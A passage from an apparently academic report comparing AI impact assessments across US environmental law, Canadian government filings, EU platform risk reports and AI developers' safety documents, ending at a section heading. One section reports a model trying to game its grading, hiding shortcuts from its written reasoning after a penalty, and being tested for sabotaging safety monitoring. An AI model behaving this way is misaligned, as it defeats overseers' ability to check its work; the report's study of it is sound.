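Other critics worry that attention to catastrophes would draw attention away from people whom AI already harms. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues made this argument in March 2023, in response to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. A company that focuses on hypothetical superintelligence can appear responsible while its products discriminate. Calculating expected deaths adds to the worry, because an assessor who multiplies even a one-in-a-million chance by eight billion lives gets 8,000 deaths,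 which almost no present harm could match.

Kolt sees the opposite imbalance, with significant resources going to well-documented harms and far fewer to threats to infrastructure and democratic institutions. Both descriptions can be right, because deployers' assessments mostly concern present harms, while the EU's Code of Practice for developers prioritizes large-scale dangers such as cyberattacks.

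*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophes but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. This counts against the idea that concern about one kind of harm reduces concern about another. The experiments did not test whether compliance staff, whose working hours are fixed, would spend less time on immediate harms if they also had to assess unlikely catastrophes.

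The amount of work therefore depends heavily on how the form is designed. If 100,000 deployers each spent ten hours on catastrophes, that would take a million hours, mostly to write the same thing. A ten-minute screening question would take about 17,000 hours. If 1% of the deployers then spent 40 hours each on a proper study, that would add 40,000 hours, bringing the total to less than 6% of the original million. The longer studies would also go to the systems most likely to need them.

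### The worst-case rule in US environmental law

#### From the worst case to credible evidence

Under the National Environmental Policy Act, a federal agency must write an environmental impact statement before taking a major action that would significantly affect the environment. The public can comment on the draft, and opponents can sue if the final statement is inadequate. Kaminski mentions in a footnote that a duty to disclose the worst case was not included in this process. But agencies did once have such a duty, under rules that the White House's Council on Environmental Quality issued in 1978.

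If an agency lacked information about significant harm, and that information was essential to the decision, the rules required the agency to obtain it unless the cost was exorbitant or nobody knew how. To go ahead without it, the agency had to weigh the need for the project against the possible harm, include a "worst case analysis", and indicate how probable the worst case was.

In *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983), a federal appeals court required the Army Corps of Engineers to analyse the loss of a supertanker's entire cargo in Galveston Bay, even though the Corps considered this a remote possibility. In another 1983 case, a court required officials to analyse the worst case for weedkillers they believed were safe, because scientists were unsure whether the chemicals caused cancer.

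Agencies complained that they could always imagine something worse. The Council came to agree, saying that the requirement could lead to "endless hypothesis and speculation", and in 1986 it replaced the worst-case analysis. An agency that could not obtain the information now had to say what was missing, explain why it mattered, summarise the credible scientific evidence and evaluate the impacts with generally accepted methods. "Reasonably foreseeable" impacts still included catastrophic ones with a low probability, provided that the analysis had credible scientific support and was not based on pure conjecture.

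The Supreme Court considered the change in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). The Forest Service had approved a ski resort in Washington State without knowing exactly how it would affect a herd of mule deer, and an appeals court had demanded a worst-case analysis. The justices unanimously held that the Act had never required one, and that courts should defer to the Council's new rule because the Council had good reason to change the old one. They accepted that the old rule could distort decisions by overemphasising speculative harms, which is the crowding-out argument. The Court added that the Act prohibits agencies from making uninformed decisions but does not prohibit unwise ones.

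#### Nuclear plants and terrorism

After the attacks of September 2001, opponents of nuclear projects argued that environmental impact statements should cover terrorism. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused, arguing in part that nobody could quantify the risk and that the law no longer required worst-case analysis.

*San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006) concerned the storage of used fuel at a Californian nuclear plant. The Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had been unreasonable in refusing to consider the environmental effects of an attack. The court said the Commission could study likely forms of attack, a plant's weak points and the possible damage without a numerical probability. It also found that the Commission's existing review of security at nuclear plants was inconsistent with its claim that the danger was too speculative to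 consider. The Commission then did a further study, concluded that the impact would not be significant and let the project go ahead. The same court upheld that outcome in 2011.

The Third Circuit took the opposite view in a 2009 case about renewing the licence of a New Jersey plant. It held that the link between renewal and an aircraft attack was too weak, because an attack would depend on terrorists and on failures of aviation security outside the Commission's control. The Supreme Court has never settled the disagreement.

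In *New York v. NRC* (2012), a third appeals court considered accidental fires and leaks in pools of used nuclear fuel, where no one else's intentions were at issue. It held that an agency must examine both the probability of an accident and its consequences, and may skip the consequences only if the probability is effectively zero. This rule, which the court imposed on a regulator, is close to the severity-first reading of the AI Act that Gasiola and colleagues propose.

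#### Particle colliders

In March 2008, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. They claimed it might create a black hole or another object that could destroy the Earth, and that the US government should have written an environmental impact statement before helping fund it.

The trial court dismissed the case because the United States had paid less than a tenth of the construction cost and did not control the project, so it was not a major federal action. In 2010 an appeals court agreed that the case could not proceed, because Wagner's fear of future harm was too speculative to give him a right to sue and the American government could not have stopped the collider. Neither court ruled on the physics. Physicists had already published safety studies on behalf of CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, but American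 law had not required them.

#### What remains after 2025

In January 2025, President Trump directed the Council to propose withdrawing its environmental rules. The Council removed all of them, including the 1986 provision on catastrophes, effective 11 April.

| Period | What an agency had to do if it could not obtain essential information | Unlikely catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| 1979–1986 | Include a worst-case analysis and indicate its probability | Covered as the worst case |
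| 1986–2025 | Say what was missing and evaluate the impacts from credible evidence | Covered if credible scientific evidence supported the analysis |
| Since April 2025 | Follow the Act and its own procedures | Covered if "reasonably foreseeable", with no government-wide definition |

The Act still requires a statement on a project's "reasonably foreseeable" environmental effects, a phrase Congress added in 2023. The decisions on terrorism and fuel pools also still apply, because they interpret the Act and not the Council's rules. But agencies now have more freedom to decide what "foreseeable" means.

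The Supreme Court widened that freedom in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of eastern Utah, and an appeals court had faulted it for not looking further into the extra drilling and refining that would follow. All eight participating justices sided with the board, and five held that courts must give agencies substantial deference about how much detail to include and how far to follow a chain of effects. An agency does not have to examine separate projects that other people may build as a result. A flaw in the statement is not enough to block a project unless there is reason to think the agency might have decided differently without it.

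### What carries over to AI

#### Credible evidence

The 1986 rule would work reasonably well for the register error, and the agency could follow it without choosing between a probability of 1 in 10 million and one of 1 in 1,000. The agency would write that it does not know how often the assistant might corrupt the register, and that this matters because pharmacies and heating programmes rely on it. It would summarise the available evidence, such as the assistant's database permissions, the supplier's tests and past failures of similar software. It would also estimate how many people could lose services and for how long.

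The test also gives a principled reason to exclude some risks, which partly answers the crowding-out worry. For example, an employer assessing a hiring tool could exclude the risk that it starts a war, because no credible evidence connects the two.

Nuclear engineers, however, have decades of accident data and accepted ways to model a fire. Scientists still disagree about which methods are credible for assessing loss of control over an AI model, so a strict reading could exclude the risks that worry people most. A deployer that cannot see the developer's tests could also truthfully report that it has found no evidence. A credible-evidence test for AI would therefore need the American rule's other requirement, to obtain essential information at a reasonable cost, and a duty on developers to supply that information.

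Requiring developers to assess misuse would revive the disagreement about terrorism. Under the Third Circuit's reasoning, a criminal who uses a model to make a weapon breaks the link between the model's release and the harm. Under the reasoning in *Seven County*, a developer could also disregard much of what other firms build on its model. The EU's definition of systemic risk, by contrast, covers harm that spreads through the value chain. A general duty to consider "foreseeable effects" might not include misuse, so legislators who want developers to assess it have to say so explicitly, as California did for biological weapons.

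#### Deference

Judges defer to federal agencies partly because they are public bodies with relevant expertise, and anyone can read their impact statements. A company that assesses its own AI system has a financial interest in the result and often keeps the assessment private. If regulators gave companies the deference that *Seven County* gives to agencies, a company could call almost any risk acceptable as long as it explained its reasoning.

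Restraint still has some merit. A regulator with a small staff cannot redo every assessment, and officials who punish candid descriptions of unlikely disasters will soon stop receiving them. One compromise would be to defer to a company on how it estimates a risk but not on whether it considered a severe risk at all. The fuel-pool decision came close to making this distinction.

#### A duty of process without a duty to stop

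An American agency can accurately describe a possible catastrophe and still approve the project, much as a deployer can go ahead after a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). The EU's Code of Practice is stricter.

A procedural duty can still delay decisions. For about two years after the 2012 decision on fuel pools, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued no final reactor licences or renewals that depended on the rejected analysis. It wrote and adopted a new analysis, then resumed licensing. The pause happened because outsiders could read what the Commission had written and ask a court to reject it. Smuha wants members of the public to have the same power over public bodies that use AI, but Article 27 does not give it to them.

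## What published assessments contain

Most assessments of AI systems stay private, unlike the nuclear regulator's analysis of fuel pools. Researchers have been able to read three main groups of documents: the algorithmic impact assessments of Canada's federal departments, the annual risk reports of the largest online platforms in the EU, and the safety frameworks and model reports of AI developers. Canada's questionnaire hardly covers society as a whole, EU law requires the platforms to consider it, and the developers write mainly about catastrophes.

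### Canada's filed assessments

Departments had published 18 assessments by April 2024, according to Joanna Redden and Fenwick McKelvey in Western News (2024). A register built by their research team listed 303 uses of AI in Canadian government agencies. In August 2024, *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) reported 22 assessments, nearly half of them for immigration department systems.

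The federal AI register opened with more than 400 systems from 42 institutions (Government of Canada, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025), which makes the gap look wider still, though many of these systems probably don't need an assessment. Some are early research projects, and *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026), which analysed all 409 entries, found that departments use 86% of the systems internally, leaving about 57 others. Some internal systems may still need an assessment, because the 2023 amendments extended the directive to internal services (*Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). A tool that ranks staff for promotion might need one, while a tool that transcribes meetings would not. The register fields listed in *Bureaucratic Silences* do not include a link to an assessment, so outsiders cannot easily tell how many departments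 have skipped one.

#### Scores and reasons

No study appears to have published the distribution of scores across the filed assessments. The assessments that researchers have discussed tend to be at the lower levels. According to the Government of Canada, the employment insurance workload system had a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, and received no deduction. Level I requires no outside review, so readers have little to check the department's answers against.

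ArriveCAN, the app that checked travellers' vaccination status during the Covid-19 pandemic, also scored low, because a failed check led only to a manual one and an officer could correct any error. Both reasons concern individual travellers, although the app was a response to a society-wide emergency.

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines one assessment much more closely. The assessment covers a system that sorts visitor visa applications by complexity and automatically finds some applicants eligible. Two of the researchers coded the department's answers and an outside review by Canada's National Research Council, then grouped the codes under bureaucratic processes, human discretion and algorithmic decision-making.

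Most answers were ticked boxes, since only nine of the 65 risk questions call for a long explanation. The department recorded that it had tested for bias and kept logs of changes and overrides, but repeatedly noted that many of these materials were not public. It gave little detail about which features of an application the system uses, how it defines complexity, or how the sorting affects the way an application is processed. It rated the system at Level II overall and its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the system can only approve eligibility and officers make every refusal.

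That reasoning covers wrongful refusals but not delay. An applicant whose file goes to the back of the queue may miss a wedding or the birth of a grandchild. To see what applicants worried about, the researchers collected 3,227 posts from immigration forums on Reddit, about 5% of which concerned visitor visas. People compared waiting times, guessed at the reasons for refusals and tried to plan around job offers and pregnancies. The posters are not a representative sample and rarely mentioned the algorithm, so the posts don't show that the system caused any delay, but they do identify delay as a harm the department could have assessed.

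The attachments to an assessment can be more informative than the form. The National Research Council's review identified the model as a decision tree and explained how the department had handled the small number of refusals in its training data. It also suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain. In another case, Kaye reports that the immigration lawyer William Tao learned from a published analysis of population groups that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how a system categorised applicants. Lawyers had previously asked for such documents with little success.

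Since 2023, Canadian departments have had to publish review findings before launching a system. The Government of Canada's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* had noted that the older rules did not require departments to publish these findings and were unclear about when to publish the assessment itself. Older and newer filings are therefore hard to compare. Officials told Kaye that quality had improved, partly because legal and subject experts now contribute to work that IT departments often used to do alone.

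#### Rare and society-wide harm

Nobody seems to have systematically checked whether the Canadian filings mention society-wide or very unlikely harms, so the evidence that they omit them is indirect. The questions concern individuals, groups and ecosystems, and assessors have few places to write about anything else.

Transport Canada's assessment of a system that checks air cargo for explosives and other threats before a plane leaves for Canada would be a good test. The system can delay an innocent shipper's parcel, which is a common but minor harm. It can also miss a bomb, which would be rare but disastrous. If the department discussed only the delay, that would be strong evidence for the critics. If it discussed both, that would show that an assessor can consider a disaster even without a prompt on the form.

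Researchers have long faced this shortage of evidence. In *Privacy impact assessment reports*, Wadhwa (2012) examined the strengths, weaknesses and effects of finished reports from five countries, and believed the paper was the first to do so. Wadhwa called for research into how closely assessors follow their country's official method, and for a central collection of reports. Canada's portal now provides such a collection for automated decisions in federal departments, but DPIAs, which are far more numerous, have no equivalent.

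### The risk reports of very large platforms

#### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act has special rules for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, these companies must assess the systemic risks from the design, functioning and use of their services every year, and again before they launch a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The Act has no single definition of systemic risk. It lists four categories instead:

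- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being

The company must consider how severe and how probable each risk is, and then reduce each risk. An independent auditor checks the company's compliance. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) explains that the company must correct any deficiencies the auditor finds and document what it did. Article 42 requires the company to publish the risk report and the audit, though it can remove confidential material.

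A platform's recommendation algorithm is an AI system, so these reports are the best available evidence of what companies write when a law requires them to consider their effects on society. Hacker and colleagues think the Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. But they also describe criticism that the Digital Services Act's open-ended list of risks lets political pressure and negotiation with the platforms determine what counts as systemic risk.

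Companies made their first assessments in 2023, but the first batch of reports did not become public until late November 2024. *DSA risk assessment reports* (Albert, 2024) describes questions about their timing, redactions and varied formats. In the same month, Calin Georgescu, an ultranationalist candidate, unexpectedly won the first round of Romania's presidential election, and local groups accused TikTok of amplifying his campaign. The digital rights group EFF uses the case to examine the merits and limits of the reports. The dates show one limit, since the 2023 assessments were already old when voters could first read them.

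#### Ratings without reasons

The broadest review, ECNL's *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026), covers three years of reports from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. It concentrates on fundamental rights and compares the reports with ECNL's earlier recommendations. Each report is more than 100 pages long. The later ones are better organised, but ECNL saw no meaningful improvement in their content.

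The companies generally list their risk categories and severity criteria, but they do not explain what level of risk they would accept or what measurements led to a particular rating. TikTok rated its remaining risk to fundamental rights as "medium" in 2025 without rating each right, so a reader cannot tell whether the concern is free expression, privacy or something else. Mantelero's method for the FRIA is meant to prevent this averaging problem. X sorts its risks into three tiers by probability and severity but does not disclose the cut-offs.

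The reports are also hard to compare with each other. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) covers eight platforms and notes that regulators have not prescribed a method, so each platform uses its own, except Facebook and Instagram, which share an owner. A common method might not solve this entirely. Hacker and colleagues cite research on a "convergence problem", in which computer scientists, social scientists and lawyers can each model a systemic risk legitimately and still get incompatible results.

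#### Numbers that do not answer the question

Some reports contain figures that sound reassuring but reveal little. X restricts the reach of some posts by labelling them. Users appealed about 2% of the labels between July 2024 and June 2025, and X reversed 1% of those it reviewed on appeal, which it interpreted as roughly 99% accuracy. For a million labelled posts, that would mean 20,000 appeals and 200 reversals. X would not have reviewed the other 980,000 labels on appeal, and the 99% figure doesn't cover harmful posts that X never labelled.

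ECNL also compares the risk reports with the platforms' separate transparency reports. In the first half of 2025, YouTube reversed 247,357 of the 483,750 decisions that users complained about, or 51%. TikTok restored about 43% of the items in its complaints while reporting that its automated moderation was over 98% accurate. The two TikTok figures could both be true. If TikTok made a million automated decisions and got 20,000 wrong, and complaints came from all 20,000 users affected by those errors and from 26,500 users whose cases were decided correctly, 43% of the complaints would succeed. But ECNL is right that TikTok should have explained the difference, because the risk to free expression depends on how many errors nobody appeals.

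Reviewers found the same weakness in how assessments address public health and children. YouTube's assessment considers whether its design could contribute to behavioural addiction in children and refers to screen-time limits. According to KGI, a research institute at Georgetown University, it does not describe whether the limits reduce that risk.

#### Elections and blame

The companies write about elections, which supports the view that assessors cover society-wide harm when the law names it. But *From First to Second Iteration*, a comparison by the European civil society groups Liberties and EPD, finds that the reports published in November 2025 show no substantive development on elections and civic discourse since the first set. EPD adds that platforms mostly attribute threats to outside actors and do not reflect on the risks from their own structure. A company that blames a foreign disinformation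 campaign can report how many fake accounts it removed without examining why its algorithm recommended those accounts to millions of people.

The contents also change with politics. LinkedIn removed references to earlier commitments on health misinformation and civic integrity from its latest report, while TikTok disclosed more about hate speech and elections, according to Digital Watch's *US platforms signal political shift in DSA risk reports*. The risk to LinkedIn's users from false health advice presumably changed less than the report's coverage of it.

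In ECNL's review, the reports covered fundamental rights less well than other risks. Most of the first reports had no section on fundamental rights, and none covered every right in the EU's Charter. ECNL found no meaningful assessment of how the platforms' own systems affect privacy. Legislators designed these assessments to cover risks to society, but the reports neglect individual rights. Critics of rights-based assessment describe the opposite problem, that it neglects effects on society, so the neglect may depend less on the type of assessment than on what a company finds awkward to discuss.

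#### How far to trust the reviewers

Most of these reviewers are advocacy groups. They chose the platforms and the standards, and they do not report having two people score the same passages separately to check for agreement. ECNL's reading of the first round also informed the DSA Civil Society Coordination Group's *Initial Analysis on the First Round of Risk Assessments Reports* (2025), so their agreement is not independent confirmation. However, ECNL gives page numbers, so readers can check findings such as whether TikTok explained its "medium" rating.

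According to Scott's *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (2025), the Commission and national authorities spent a year reviewing the companies' reports to produce an overview of the most prominent and recurrent risks. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), a critique of that overview, argues that regulators need to examine the companies' assessments critically and draw on outside research, because otherwise the overview will also miss any risk that every platform overlooks.

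### What AI developers publish

Besides their safety frameworks, developers publish system cards or model reports, which describe the tests run on a particular model. Much of this material goes beyond what California's SB 53 requires or concerns models that the law does not cover.

#### Grading the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the most detailed grading, scores twelve developers on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in AI and in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the companies had set a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate, set a capability level at which they would pause development, or adopted a systematic way to look for unknown risks.

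The last of these gaps matters most for the comparison with rights-based assessment. A developer that tests for biological weapons and cyberattacks will learn something about those two dangers, but it may be no better than a benefits agency at noticing a catastrophe it has not listed.

The graders chose a demanding standard because the public may expect as much assurance from AI companies as from other dangerous industries, though nuclear engineers have had decades to develop their standards. The frameworks they graded are promises about future assessments, and a company's actual practices could be better or worse than what it commits to in writing. Several companies have also rewritten their frameworks since the grading, so the scores describe the frameworks as they stood in 2025.

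Another weakness, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), is that many frameworks do not explicitly link a model's abilities to their possible effects in the real world. For example, a test may show that a model can answer difficult questions about viruses, but not how many more people could cause an outbreak with its help. The report also cites research on companies' earlier voluntary commitments, which found that they did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on protecting their models' weights from theft. A stolen model can be far more dangerous than an unmarked picture, so good performance on the visible commitments is weak evidence about the others.

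#### Two documents from autumn 2026

Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) shows how a company uses a threshold to make a decision from test results. Anthropic has a lower threshold for help with existing chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel weapons. It treated Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In November, it judged that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold.

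Outsiders can compare these conclusions with the company's published rules and argue about its reasoning. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz did so in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and agreed with the November judgement, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Repeating the tests is much harder, because full details of the most dangerous tasks could help someone build a weapon and the public version of a model has safeguards that hide some of what it can do. SB 53 may not have required the Opus card, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less computing power than the law's threshold.

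Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) covers a different danger, that a model might undermine the people who supervise it. In Google's tests, Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring when tempted to. In rare cases during training, however, it tried to game its grading.

The document also describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gave this as an example of why it doesn't penalise written reasoning. The platforms' risk reports contain few comparable measurements of a safeguard backfiring.

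Researchers outside Google cannot inspect that training run, but they could look for the same effect in models they train themselves. The sabotage result is harder to interpret. If a model sabotaged monitoring in one of every 1,000 situations, a developer that ran 1,000 independent tests would have a 37% chance of seeing no sabotage. The model might also behave differently when it recognises a test.

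### Comparing the documents

| | Canadian assessments | Platform risk reports | Developers' documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | One system and one use, mostly in ticked answers | A whole platform, with broad risks and grouped ratings | One model, with named dangers and thresholds; little about particular uses |
| Evidence | A score from the department's own answers; sometimes an outside review | Selected figures, often without a baseline | Test results, with a weaker link to real-world harm |
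| Disclosure | Whole form public; many supporting materials are not | Report and audit public, with redactions | Framework and summaries public; dangerous details and the full EU model report are not |
| Consequences | The level determines the safeguards | The company must reduce the risks; fines of up to 6% of turnover | The company's own framework determines the response; a fine of up to $1 million in California for breaking it |

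The law's list of topics influences what assessors write. The platforms' reports cover elections and the developers' reports cover weapons, while Canada's form has no questions about either. This supports the critics' claim about scope and suggests that legislators could widen a rights-based assessment by adding questions to it. Adding questions may not achieve much on its own, however, since the platforms still rated risks without showing why in their third round of assessments.

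The developers' documents contain the strongest evidence of the three groups, at least on the dangers they cover. Thresholds may be the reason, since Anthropic had to decide whether each model had reached a stated level of ability, whereas TikTok could write "medium" without committing itself to anything. But some of the vagueness in the platforms' reports comes from the subject, because a developer can test a model on its own computers, while a platform can't rerun an election without its algorithm.

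### The assessments nobody can read

All of this evidence comes from organisations that published something. These Canadian departments, very large platforms and leading AI developers have more staff and face more scrutiny than an ordinary employer or landlord. Most DPIAs are private, although the EU's data protection supervisor has reviewed how the EU's own institutions carry them out. No deployer has yet had to complete a FRIA.

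Publication could bias the sample in either direction. A company that expects journalists to read its report may do more careful work, or its lawyers may remove frank statements. A private DPIA might therefore contain a warning about a disaster that the same company would leave out of a public document.

Published collections also miss some of the assessments that worked best. If a Canadian department's first draft reveals a serious danger and the department drops the project before launch, it may never publish the assessment. The portal would then contain the systems that officials considered safe enough to use, so even a researcher who read every file on it could underestimate how often assessments had stopped bad projects.

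## What surveys and interviews of assessors find

Because most assessments stay private, researchers have also asked assessors how they work, but there are few such studies. The scoping review *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild*, by Iwaya and colleagues, found only four quantitative studies of how organisations use privacy impact assessments in practice. The best evidence on AI and data protection comes from an EU interview study, a small survey of DPIA teams and two reviews of the EU's own institutions. Studies of people who assess catastrophic risk are even rarer.

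### Interviews about high-risk AI

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) published its interview study, *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence*, in December 2025. Researchers interviewed 38 people between summer 2024 and early 2025: 11 providers, 10 deployers, five people whose organisations were both, and 12 experts, such as academics and former staff. The interviews concerned systems in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The researchers also spoke to 18 members of the public.

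None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly looked at data protection, technical matters, and legal or business risks, and some also tested for bias. One education provider did use a structured risk analysis, aligned with the GDPR and the AI Act, but others worked informally. One provider held quarterly meetings to discuss the assumptions behind its test data. A deployer in the asylum field treated it as an "unspoken premise" that its system did not compromise the rights to asylum, a fair trial and non-discrimination.

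| Area | Interviews with providers and deployers | Risks they mentioned | A relevant right that none of them mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asylum | 6 | Bias or data protection (all six); access to a remedy (five) | Protection against removal or extradition |
| Education | 5 | Bias (all five); privacy or data protection (four) | Education |
| Employment | 4 | Mainly bias, for example by gender or ethnicity | Freedom to choose an occupation |
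| Law enforcement | 3 | Bias (one); the other two knew of no particular risks | Presumption of innocence |
| Public benefits | 8 | Bias (five); privacy or data protection (five) | Social security |

The last column slightly overstates what people missed. Several interviewees in education recognised that a tool for testing children's reading could give wrong results, although they did not connect this with the right to education. The connection is still useful, because an assessor who makes it will ask whether a low score puts a child in an easier class.

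The same gap appeared in asylum cases. The provider of a tool that recognises dialects saw no risk to the right to asylum, but then said that the tool's evidence might influence the decision. An expert said that if the tool fails to recognise an applicant's dialect, officials will presume that the applicant is lying.

Providers and deployers knew more about discrimination than those FRA had interviewed for a 2020 report, but this knowledge did not always change what they did. For example, one deployer in employment measured bias by gender and age but introduced no new processes or policies as a result. Interviewees relied heavily on human oversight as a safeguard. In most cases, FRA could not tell why they had chosen a particular safeguard or whether anyone had tested it.

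#### Disagreement about the same system

The researchers had picked systems that looked likely to be high-risk under the AI Act. Some interviewees agreed with that classification, some disagreed, and others could not decide. People discussing the same system sometimes gave different answers.

Some interviewees gave reasons that had no basis in the Act. One thought a system was not high-risk because it processed no personal data, and another because safeguards had ruled out every risk. Others relied on the Article 6(3) filter. The provider of a reading test, for example, argued that the test performed a narrow procedural task within a larger system. By contrast, an interviewee who worked on social insurance claims considered decisions about people's health classifications high-risk with or without AI, because a mistake could deny support to someone who has difficulty working.

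Whether a deployer may need a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) also depends on how the provider classifies the system. These interviews took place before the Commission had issued guidance on classification, and its 2026 draft guidelines may have settled some of the disagreements.

#### The study's limits

FRA says its findings are partial and do not represent all providers and deployers. The researchers struggled to find suitable systems and willing interviewees, possibly because of legal uncertainty and a lack of trust. They promised anonymity, so they had to leave out details that would identify a system. The line between provider and deployer was not always clear. The researchers did not compare countries because the areas they covered differed by country.

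The AI Act's duties did not yet apply, so interviewees who had not done a rights assessment were not violating them. The study supports the complaint that assessors consider too few rights, but its five areas exclude critical infrastructure, so it cannot show whether a water company considers the risk of mass poisoning.

### How teams carry out DPIAs

Hansen, Runge and colleagues (2026), in *Illuminating the DPIA Blackbox*, surveyed people who had taken part in DPIAs, whether or not the processing involved AI. They collected 30 responses between 6 March and 1 April 2025 and discarded one because its answers were inconsistent. Of the remaining 29 respondents, 38% were data protection officers, and 62% worked for organisations with at least 1,000 employees.

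#### Who does the work, and how

Teams were usually small, with two to four members in 45% of cases and five to seven in another 34%. More than four-fifths of teams included a data protection officer, an IT expert and a specialist in the activity under assessment. Only five of the 29 respondents reported that they included a representative of the people affected, and only four that they included an outside processor.

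Most teams write their DPIAs by hand. Nine in ten respondents used a text template, two used dedicated software and one used AI. About two-thirds used a risk management framework to identify risks, and similar shares used an internal list of risks or consulted colleagues. A list helps a team remember familiar problems, such as a leaked file, but it may not help with something like the mass register error, which has never happened. Discussion (used by 55%) and threat modelling (used by 38%), in which a team works through ways someone could attack or misuse a system, are more likely to reveal a new risk.

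Most respondents asked outside processors for information, but only 38% involved third parties in describing the processing, and 34% did not involve them at any stage. For an AI tool, those third parties include the people who know the model best.

#### Time

The researchers asked respondents to name up to three main challenges in doing a DPIA. The most common was the complexity of the processing (79%), followed by lack of time (59%). Lack of expertise (24%) and unclear legal requirements (14%) were much less common. All four respondents with one or two years of experience named lack of time, so some of the pressure may ease with practice. The researchers did not measure how many hours a DPIA takes.

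These percentages are imprecise because only 29 people responded. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share of assessors who consider lack of time a main challenge could be anywhere from about 40% to 75%. Hansen and colleagues instead recruited through social media and professional networks, and they acknowledge that their respondents are probably more involved in data protection than the average employee.

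#### What happens to the result

Only 7% of respondents said that their organisation publishes its DPIAs, while 41% share them on request. More than half review each DPIA at least once a year, and 7% never do. When the process changes, 59% of the organisations review the DPIA.

Hansen and colleagues point out that, on a strict reading of the GDPR, the other 41% would be breaking the law. That reading may be too strict, because the duty to review depends on a change in risk, and not every process change alters the risk. For AI, it is more worrying that only 52% review a DPIA when the information system changes, as it does when a supplier replaces the model inside a tool.

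Seventeen respondents rated their own DPIAs as good or very good, 11 as acceptable and one as poor. The survey contains no independent check of those ratings.

### What the EU's supervisor found when it read the documents

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) has twice sent questionnaires to the EU's institutions and also read some of their DPIAs. The institutions follow their own data protection regulation, whose DPIA rules closely match the GDPR's.

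#### The 2020 survey

In its survey, the EDPS (2020) received 40 replies and 17 finished DPIAs. The DPIAs ranged from five to 55 pages and averaged a little over 16. The EDPS thought five pages too short for a meaningful assessment, though it considered length a weak indicator of quality.

Several institutions had assessed security cameras at buildings on possible routes for political demonstrations. Almost none of their assessments mentioned that cameras might discourage people from protesting or speaking freely, although the supervisor's guidance gave this example. Some had instead identified the demonstrators as a security risk. The omission supports the criticism that assessors overlook harm to society, and suggests that mentioning a harm in guidance is not enough to make them consider it.

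Comments from data protection officers help explain such omissions. One wrote that colleagues saw data processing as "something ethereal" with no direct effect on people's lives. Another had noticed officials toning down risks or choosing safeguards that suited the institution, without recording why. Other respondents found the exercise valuable, and one said it had helped the controller identify risk scenarios and improve the processing.

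Nineteen of 28 data protection officers said they were very satisfied with their own involvement in data protection impact assessments (DPIAs). This is weak evidence that the assessments were good, because some respondents had not yet worked on one. Others complained that they had to write most of the DPIA themselves, although the law gives that job to the controller.

#### The 2024 survey

*EDPS DPIA Survey 2024* (García Sánchez, 2024) presents preliminary results from a larger exercise. The EDPS contacted 72 institutions. It asked most of them for their last two DPIAs, and asked the Commission, the Parliament and the Council's secretariat for their last ten. It received 79 DPIAs.

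| What the EDPS looked for | Result, out of 79 DPIAs |
|---|---|
| An adequate assessment of risks to people's rights and freedoms | 37 fell short |
| The minimum content on necessity and proportionality | 15 lacked it |
| A record of the data protection officer's input | 45 had one |
| A record of consulting representatives of the people affected | 3 had one |

Nearly half of the documents fell short on the main purpose of a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). Many relied too heavily on information security, and some institutions identified risks but ignored them in the assessment. Others gave numerical scores without explaining how they reached them. These results are more reliable than the assessors' ratings of their own work, because the supervisor's staff read the documents and the institutions could not send only their best ones.

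The sample was somewhat selective, however, because the EDPS asked only for DPIAs where the institution had decided not to consult it. This would leave out any case the institution considered too risky to approve alone, though such cases were rare. Several institutions had never consulted the EDPS because, they said, their safeguards always reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The EDPS had expected more consultations than it received.

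The final report on the survey covers only administrative data, according to the EDPS. It leaves out police and criminal justice work by bodies such as Europol, where a mistake could do far more damage than in staff recruitment.

Institutions did best with checklists that included full instructions and examples, particularly when they had to justify each tick. García Sánchez also found that some templates left no room for risks unrelated to information security. Outsourcing did not help much, since none of the best practices came from a DPIA that an outside firm had written.

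### People who assess catastrophic risk

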